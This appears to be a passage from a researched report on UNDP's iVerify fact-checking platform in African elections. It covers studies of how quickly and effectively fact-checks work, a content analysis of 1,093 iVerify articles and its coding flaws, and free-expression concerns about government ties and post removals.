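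Other projects were fighting false claims in Kenya. A consortium called MAPEMA used AI tools to monitor social media for the National Cohesion and Integration Commission. The commission received more than 600 cases, 240 of which were identified as false information, and Meta, TikTok and Twitter helped remove or label harmful content. According to GPPi, MAPEMA's counter-messaging reached over 27.9 million Kenyans. As in Liberia, so much was happening at once that nobody could have credited a fall in false beliefs to iVerify alone.

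### The timing trap

Michael Asiedu, a political scientist at the University of St. Gallen, studied why Kenya's fact-checkers struggled in 2022 despite their experience and resources. *The timing trap* (Asiedu, 2026) draws on interviews with practitioners and an analysis of about 150 fact-checks. Neither the article's abstract nor Asiedu's summary in The Standard, *How Kenya's election misinformation spreads faster than facts* (2026), mentions iVerify, though the summary names Africa Check, PesaCheck and Debunk Media. The study is useful evidence about the conditions iVerify faced, but it does not measure iVerify's performance.

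False claims spread faster than anyone can check them, and careful checking is slow because it involves calls to institutions and editorial review. In a polarised election, people also judge a correction by which side it seems to help. These problems make each other worse. For example, a team could save a day by publishing before the electoral commission replied, but if it made a mistake, partisans would have a good reason to distrust it.

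Asiedu's clearest example is a forged notice on the electoral commission's letterhead announcing 6,000 new polling stations in areas that favoured one candidate. It began to spread on WhatsApp and Twitter on 14 July. Africa Check confirmed that it was fake and published a correction on 18 July. By then, people had shared the notice thousands of times.

iVerify had been open for two weeks when the notice appeared, but its automatic searches did not cover WhatsApp or Twitter, and its toxicity filter would probably have missed such a formal text on Facebook. Someone would have had to report the notice or spot it by hand.

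The example shows that a competent organisation can take four days to refute a simple forgery. The correction may still have come early enough to be useful, since it appeared 22 days before the vote. Whether it helped depends on how many of the people who had seen the notice also saw the correction, which a count of shares does not measure.

Debunking a claim quickly does not solve the problem on its own either. After voting closed, a prominent politician claimed that the police had arrested and kidnapped a member of the Kenya Kwanza alliance. Local media quickly debunked the story, but the Mozilla Foundation recorded that it kept spreading across platforms without labels.

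Asiedu bases the political part of the trap on fact-checkers who said that people accused them of bias whichever claim they checked. These accusations show that some people resented the corrections, but not how many readers rejected them. Fact-checking also became harder when four election commissioners publicly disowned the presidential results moments before the declaration, because the commission was no longer a single authority that fact-checkers could cite.

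Asiedu treats Kenya as a "least-likely case", a place where one would least expect fact-checking to fail. By this reasoning, if fact-checking struggled there, it should also struggle in countries with fewer resources. Kenya's fact-checkers were well resourced, but in The Standard, Asiedu also places Kenya close to the worst case for organised disinformation, polarisation and distrust of institutions. A poorer country with a calmer election might do better. Asiedu makes a similar point about Ghana in 2024, where a coalition of fact-checkers was ready before polling day and the losing candidate conceded quickly. That fits the theory, though the quick concession might have kept Ghana calm even without fact-checkers.

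### What happens when people read a fact-check

Experimental results are more encouraging. In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood ran simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned people to see a false claim, the claim followed by a fact-check, or neither, and then asked how far they believed the claim. Across 22 fact-checks, reading the correction reduced false belief by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

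A newer trial in South Africa more closely matched how people receive information in daily life. In *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks* (2025), Jeremy Bowles, Kevin Croke, Horacio Larreguy and colleagues encouraged people to follow fact-checks sent every two weeks on WhatsApp for six months, as text or podcasts. Participants absorbed the corrections and also became better at recognising new false claims. For iVerify, this suggests that regular fact-checks can do more than correct individual rumours.

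These results count against the idea that people refuse to be corrected. They don't contradict the rest of Asiedu's argument, because the researchers made sure participants received the fact-checks or encouraged participants to follow them, whereas people in a campaign have to come across a correction among everything else on their phones. Neither Nigeria nor South Africa was holding a national election when Porter and Wood ran their experiments in 2020, so readers may also have been more open to correction than Kenyans were in August 2022.

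Even a persuasive fact-check has little effect if few people read it. Suppose that 200,000 people believe a forged notice, 2% of them read the fact-check, and half of those readers change their minds. The fact-check corrects 2,000 people, or 1% of the believers. Persuading every reader would raise that to only 2%, but reaching 20% of the believers and still persuading half would correct 20,000 people, or 10%. iVerify was little known in Kenya, so it probably had much more to gain from reaching more people than from writing better fact-checks.

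Fact-checkers can avoid the delay by publishing before a false claim appears. Kenyan fact-checkers did this to some extent in 2022, publishing explainers on how officials tally votes and how people forge documents. Asiedu recommends that electoral commissions and public broadcasters do the same, since they know the procedures and have a national audience. Explainers can help counter predictable lies about polling stations and counting, but they could not have refuted the kidnapping story, which depended on facts about a particular night.

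Asiedu also wants coalitions to continue between elections, and more support for contributors who can monitor claims in local languages. The evaluators likewise advised keeping iVerify running after a vote. Kenya votes again in August 2027, so a launch six to nine months ahead would fall between November 2026 and February 2027. In August 2026, Omwoyo said the Media Council was strengthening its fact-checking for the 2027 election, according to the Kenya News Agency (2026). UNDP and the council do not appear to have announced a relaunch of iVerify.

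## What 1,093 published fact-checks show, and the dispute over neutrality

*Comparing Fact-checking Efforts across Five Countries in Sub-Saharan Africa* is the largest study of iVerify's published work. Katerina Tsetsura, Kehinde Adesina and Adegbemi Aderemi of the University of Oklahoma collected every iVerify article they could retrieve from the Democratic Republic of Congo, Liberia, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Zambia up to March 2025. They recorded each article's topic and verdict, where the claim came from and what evidence the fact-checkers used. The study leaves out Kenya, although Tsetsura, its lead author, had run UNDP's evaluation there. The researchers did not study readers, so their results don't show what effect the articles had.

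| Country | Articles | First and last article | Coded as politics | Verdict counts reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Congo | 224 | December 2023 – March 2025 | 60 (27%) | 89 false |
| Liberia | 109 | March 2023 – January 2024 | 51 (47%) | – |
| Nigeria | 107 | October 2023 – December 2024 | 35 (33%) | – |
| Sierra Leone | 391 | March 2023 – March 2025 | 239 (61%) | 172 true, 157 false |
| Zambia | 262 | July 2021 – March 2025 | 162 (62%) | 111 false |

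Sierra Leone's total is consistent with UNDP's count of more than 450 stories by September 2025, since the team was adding about 12 a month. Liberia's total is about double the 51 reports UNDP counted during the elections, probably because the researchers covered ten months and many subjects unrelated to the vote.

Politics was the most common topic in every country. General local news came second overall with 308 articles, followed by security, war and terrorism with 102. In Congo, politics had just one more article than local news, and 32 articles were about sport. Even in Sierra Leone, only 16% of the articles, or about 63, were about elections. UNDP designed iVerify for elections, but the host organisations turned it into a general fact-checking service.

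Tsetsura and colleagues conclude that many local partners saw little value in continuing after an election once UNDP's money ran out. Their own dates suggest otherwise for three of the five countries. Teams in Congo, Sierra Leone and Zambia were still publishing in March 2025, 14 months to three and a half years after the elections they had launched for. Liberia fits the conclusion better, since its last article appeared three months after the vote.

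### Verdicts and evidence

All five sites used the verdicts true, false and unproven, but the local teams chose their other labels themselves. The Congolese site used "wrong" instead of "misleading" and added a label for hate speech. Liberia's site had as many as eight verdicts, including "exaggerated", "mostly correct" and "out of context". A real photograph with a false date might therefore be "misleading" in Nigeria and "out of context" in Liberia, even if both teams agreed about it. Most sites also had a "toxic" label for abusive posts.

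Every article from Sierra Leone and Zambia had a verdict. Some Liberian articles had none, some Congolese verdicts were incomplete, and several countries had articles with more than one verdict.

Tsetsura and colleagues write that Sierra Leone was the only country where true verdicts outnumbered false ones. They suggest that radio and face-to-face outreach may have attracted a wider range of questions, including some about accurate claims. Editorial policy could also explain the difference, because teams elsewhere might decide that a claim they have confirmed isn't worth an article. The ratio doesn't measure how much of what Sierra Leoneans hear is true, because people tend to ask about things they already doubt.

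Congo may also have had more true verdicts than false ones, as Sierra Leone did. The researchers' comparison table lists "true" first among Congo's verdicts, and it presumably orders verdicts by frequency, as it does topics. In the text, however, "false" is the most common verdict for Congo, with 89. The table and text also conflict on Liberia, where "misleading" comes first in the table and "false" in the text.

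The use of evidence varied too. In Sierra Leone, 378 of the 391 articles cited evidence, and 213 recorded in-person checks. In Congo, 184 of the 224 articles relied on news media or journalists, but 104 of the claims had also come from news media or journalists. Checking one news report against another works well if the second outlet did its own reporting, but both may have copied the same mistake.

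The iVerify sites in Zambia and Nigeria published some verdicts without links or references. The researchers blame local organisations for not following UNDP's standard. However, these were also the two sites that were offline, so the researchers recovered their articles from the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. They warn that it can miss whole articles and content that loads separately from the main page, so it may also have missed some of the references.

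### How far to trust the numbers

One researcher coded all the articles from Sierra Leone and Zambia, and another coded those from Congo, Liberia and Nigeria. They first both coded the same ten articles and compared their decisions. They disagreed about how to distinguish politics from local news and how to handle missing or unclear verdicts. They then tightened the definitions and kept discussing difficult cases, but did not calculate how often they agreed.

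Some apparent differences between countries may therefore be due to who coded the articles. Politics made up just over 60% of the articles in both countries that the first researcher coded, and between 27% and 47% in the other three. The categories used for the main channels of false claims also differ by coder. The table lists platforms such as Facebook and X for Congo, Liberia and Nigeria, but only broad groups such as "social media" and "traditional media" for Sierra Leone and Zambia.

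Topics also overlap, so the table contains 1,318 topic labels for 1,093 articles. Liberia's 109 articles have 214 labels, almost two each, while Congo's 224 articles have 227. The same person coded both countries. The high count for religion in Liberia (50 articles) may therefore partly reflect a habit of adding second labels.

For politics, the main topic, Tsetsura and colleagues count 435 articles in their text (40% of the total) and 547 in their table (50%). Overlap does not explain the difference. The country figures in the table add up to 547, so that number looks more reliable. The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. Nigeria has 10 articles on the economy in the text and 15 in the table, and Liberia's last update is August 2023 in one place and January 2024 in another.

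The broad findings hold despite these problems. Politics was the most common topic in every country under either count, and the variety of labels is visible on the sites themselves. Rankings of countries by topic or verdict are much less reliable.

The study offers weaker evidence about iVerify's audience. The researchers say their results indirectly support concerns about iVerify's limited reach outside cities, and they cite earlier work for those concerns, including *Media Literacy and Fact-checking as Proactive and Reactive Responses to Misinformation* (Matanji, Tully and colleagues, 2024). That paper draws on 42 interviews with media professionals in Kenya and Senegal between March and June 2021, before iVerify had a working version, so the interviews are not evidence about iVerify's reach, though they can help explain the difficulties of fact-checking in general.

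Tsetsura's earlier work for UNDP does not seem to have softened the criticism, since she and her colleagues call iVerify "well-meaning but inconsistently executed". But because of that work, the Kenya evaluation and this study are not fully independent. The researchers write that their findings on official sources and untraceable claims match previous research, which includes a 2025 conference paper on Kenya by Tsetsura and the other two leaders of the evaluation.

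### What people did and what software did

According to Tsetsura and colleagues, individual journalists or local teams did most of the claim analysis and evidence gathering. The articles rarely mentioned AI. The researchers give the examples of Perplexity, an AI search engine, and reverse image search, but neither is among iVerify's documented components. They conclude that their findings contradict UNDP's early optimism about AI.

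The result is unsurprising given iVerify's design. Sorting posts and matching repeated claims happen before the article is written, and a fact-checker has little reason to tell readers that a classifier put a post in the queue. The researchers also partly assumed their answer. In describing their method, they write that the articles represent human efforts because trained professionals carry out the verification.

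The study is fairly good evidence that people did the investigating, but it cannot show how many of the claims were found by software. The host organisations could count how many published fact-checks began with a tipline message, a staff search or an automatic search, because iVerify's dashboard records where each item came from. None of the five sites disclosed what share of queries came from the public.

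The researchers suggest that relying on manual work may have made the fact-checks less consistent. More AI would not have helped much with the faults they found, because a toxicity classifier cannot supply a missing reference. A publishing form that requires a verdict and at least one source could prevent fact-checks from being published without them. The AI monitoring that UNDP announced for Zambia in 2026 came after the study's data ended, so the study did not assess it.

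### The free-expression argument

People choose the claims, sources and verdicts, which gives them some power over public debate. *UN rolls out AI-powered tool to help nations stamp down so-called 'misinformation'*, Joseph MacKinnon's article in the conservative American outlet The Blaze, calls iVerify a "speech-policing tool" for stamping out dissenting views. MacKinnon objects to iVerify's links with organisations that took money from Facebook, Google and George Soros. He also treats the option to update a fact-check as a sign that iVerify's designers expect false reports.

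Much of this criticism is weak. Publishing a fact-check doesn't remove the original post, and any honest newsroom needs a way to correct its mistakes. MacKinnon gives no example of an opinion that iVerify suppressed. He also exaggerates the software's role when he describes an AI with a "left-leaning cleanup crew".

MacKinnon's criticism is stronger on hate speech, because the UN's definition includes "pejorative" language about someone's identity. ARTICLE 19 (2024), an international free-expression organisation, makes the same point more carefully in its comments on a draft UN code of conduct for digital platforms. It argues that the definition covers lawful speech and is too vague to show which speech governments may restrict. The comments are about the code, not iVerify, but iVerify's teams label hate speech as well as false claims.

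ARTICLE 19 also argues that governments may not restrict a statement merely because it is untrue. International law requires a further reason, such as protecting public health or other people's rights. Governments often spread disinformation, and many countries' regulators are not independent. A government could therefore use a vague commitment to "information integrity" as an excuse to silence critics. The UN published the final text as a set of global principles in June 2024. Global Partners Digital (2024), which also commented on the draft, welcomed several changes but still had concerns about how they would work in practice.

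A fact-check passes this test easily, since it answers speech with more speech. The danger comes when someone uses the verdict to remove a post or punish its author, and that risk depends partly on national law. The Centre for Law and Democracy's *Submission on an Annual Thematic Report on Disinformation* (2021) describes a 2018 Kenyan law under which knowingly publishing false information that causes panic could be punished with ten years in prison. The law's status was uncertain in 2021. In 2014, Zambia's High Court struck down the country's ban on false news. A "false" verdict on an iVerify site could therefore be much more dangerous for an author in one country than in the other.

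Fact-checkers seem to have rarely used hate-speech labels. Neither "toxic" nor "hate speech" was among the three most frequent verdicts in any of the five African countries.

### Official sources

Academic critics worry less about the UN than about national governments. Tsetsura and colleagues cite research warning that people may see fact-checkers who rely on official sources as reinforcing the dominant political story. They say their findings confirm this criticism, but their evidence is limited. They rank government among the top three sources of verification in Sierra Leone and Nigeria, though first in neither. It falls outside the top three in Congo and Liberia, and they give no ranking for Zambia. An analysis of articles also cannot establish that the public thought the teams were biased.

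Fact-checkers sometimes need official sources. The electoral commission, for example, is the obvious body to ask about a notice that polling has moved to another day. Officials are less reliable when the claim concerns their own conduct. The Centre for Law and Democracy cites a survey of 1,406 journalists and media workers early in the Covid-19 pandemic, in which 46% named political leaders and elected officials among their main sources of disinformation and a quarter named government agencies or their spokespeople.

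In Zambia, "government or politician" was the most common source of the claims that iVerify checked, which suggests that the team was willing to examine powerful people. But the category combines ministers and opposition candidates, so it cannot show whether the team treated both sides alike. UNDP wanted host organisations to reduce bias in their choice of topics, but the indicators for that goal in its monitoring framework count stories and narratives without recording which party made the claim or benefited from the verdict.

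Electoral commissions are the hardest cases because they are often both iVerify's partners and the subject of rumours. On Zambia's election day in 2021, iVerify helped refute an accusation against an officer of the commission, one of its partners. In Liberia, the commission's Samuel Cole told UNDP that the tool had been "very indispensable" because Local Voices had fact-checked attempts to discredit the commission. Even if those fact-checks were all correct, a voter who distrusts the commission has reason to discount a verdict from its partner, unless the evidence comes from someone else, such as an election observer who was present.

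### UNDP's safeguards and the hosts it chose

UNDP's main answer is its promise to assess host organisations before each deployment, including whether they respect freedom of expression and of the press. UNDP had earlier promised, in wording quoted by The Blaze, that iVerify "will not be misused in ways that would undermine freedom of expression". The current wording on UNDP's page focuses more on the host's character, which UNDP can at least investigate beforehand.

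UNDP has a retraction policy in addition to its three reviewers. In *AI-powered information platform to combat misinformation and hate speech*, an early entry in the Digital Public Goods Alliance's registry, UNDP also promised security and privacy audits for each new country and said it would publish any outside request for data. These measures could protect people whose names and WhatsApp numbers iVerify holds, for example if the police wanted to know who had reported a politician's post, but they don't make the verdict impartial.

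The Centre for Law and Democracy recommends supporting independent fact-checkers, a model close to UNDP's. It criticises fact-checking units inside governments, such as one in Mexico's state news agency and one in India's Press Information Bureau. The Indian unit raised concerns that it would mainly defend the government's reputation.

Most of iVerify's hosts fit that advice, since they are journalists' groups, media organisations or, in Zambia, a development organisation. In Malawi the host is MISA Malawi, a press-freedom group whose president described iVerify to UNDP as "our considered effort" to improve the information people receive. Such a group would be an unlikely host for a censorship project. Two other hosts are closer to the state. The Media Council of Kenya is a statutory regulator of journalism, and the University of Lubumbashi in Congo is a public university. These ties don't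 prove bias, but UNDP does not appear to have published its assessments of the hosts, so outsiders cannot see how it weighed them.

Governments are more visible among the partners. In Nigeria, the International Press Centre's collaborators included the National Broadcasting Commission, the Nigerian Press Council and the electoral commission. According to NDR's *iVerify Platform Debuts in Nigeria to Fact-Check Misleading Information*, the broadcasting regulator and the press council attended a planning meeting with editors' and journalists' associations, where everyone endorsed the platform. A radio station might reasonably worry about a "false" verdict from a project whose partners include the station's regulator. NDR and the Oklahoma researchers report no case in which a regulator acted on such a verdict.

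Private owners can threaten independence too. At the same meeting, the centre's director, Lanre Arogundade, said fact-checkers needed their own platform because large news outlets were reluctant to publish findings "unfavourable to their paymasters". iVerify may have helped Nigerian fact-checkers avoid that pressure, but it may also have brought them closer to the state.

Zambia's 2026 arrangement went further, with iVerify now operating under a coalition that includes both the electoral commission and the Ministry of Information and Media, according to UNDP's *Zambia Launches National Action Coalition to Strengthen Information Integrity*. ITWeb's *Zambia declares AI content security threat* reports that before the August vote, the ministry's permanent secretary, Thabo Kawana, called AI-generated misinformation a threat to national security and linked the government's call for collective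 fact-checking to iVerify's relaunch. At the time, critics were accusing the government of stifling private media, and the communications regulator had provisionally shut four radio stations in the region where Kawana spoke, saying their signals interfered with aircraft systems.

None of this shows that the government influenced a verdict. iVerify's team could have been fair and still lost the trust of people who heard a government official praise its work. UNDP makes that loss of trust more likely because one of iVerify's principles is to combine the strengths of civil society, media, companies and government. Officials can help a fact-checker get answers quickly, but they could do so as sources, without being partners in the project.

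### From label to removal

iVerify's documented software has no component for deleting posts on other sites, but posts have come down after its fact-checks in Zambia and Liberia. In Zambia, according to UNDP, the people who produced the content removed it and published retractions.

Lenka Homolkova, the UNDP adviser who reported the Liberian removals, did not say who was responsible for them. But she told UNDP that the tool worked because "nobody wants to be seen as lying", which suggests that at least some people deleted their own posts out of embarrassment. If so, the Liberian removals were like the Zambian retractions, and a free-expression group has little to object to, because an author who withdraws a false claim after reading the evidence does so freely.

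It would be different if a platform had deleted the posts after a complaint, and much more serious if an official had pressured the people who wrote them. UNDP's descriptions do not rule out official involvement. In 2022 UNDP wrote that iVerify alerts "the public and institutions" to false narratives, and after the Zambian pilot an official said it had brought several groups closer together, including law enforcement. UNDP did not explain what the police or other institutions were meant to do with the information.

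The evidence therefore shows that labelling a post can lead to its removal, but not how often this happens or whether the removals were voluntary. UNDP's monitoring framework has no indicator for removed posts. If host organisations recorded who took each post down, UNDP could show whether authors were correcting themselves or being silenced.
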